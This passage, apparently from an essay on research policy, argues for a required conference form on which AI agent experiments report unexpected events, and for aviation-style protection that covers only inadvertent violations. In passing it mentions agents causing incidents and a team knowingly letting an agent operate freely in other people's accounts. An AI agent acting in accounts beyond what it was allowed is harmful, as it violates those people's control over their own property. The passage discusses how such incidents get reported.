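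A required form would change the incentives a little. When every team has to report its unexpected events, one team's admission stands out less, and "not checked" looks worse than "two incidents in 400 runs". Some teams might respond by looking less carefully, which the question about logs would only partly reveal. A conference could promise not to reject a paper for honestly reporting an accident, although it can't offer immunity from a lawsuit. NeurIPS already comes close to such a promise, since answering "no" on its checklist is typically not a reason for rejection. As in aviation, the promise could cover only inadvertent violations, so it wouldn't protect a team that knowingly let an agent operate freely in other people's accounts.
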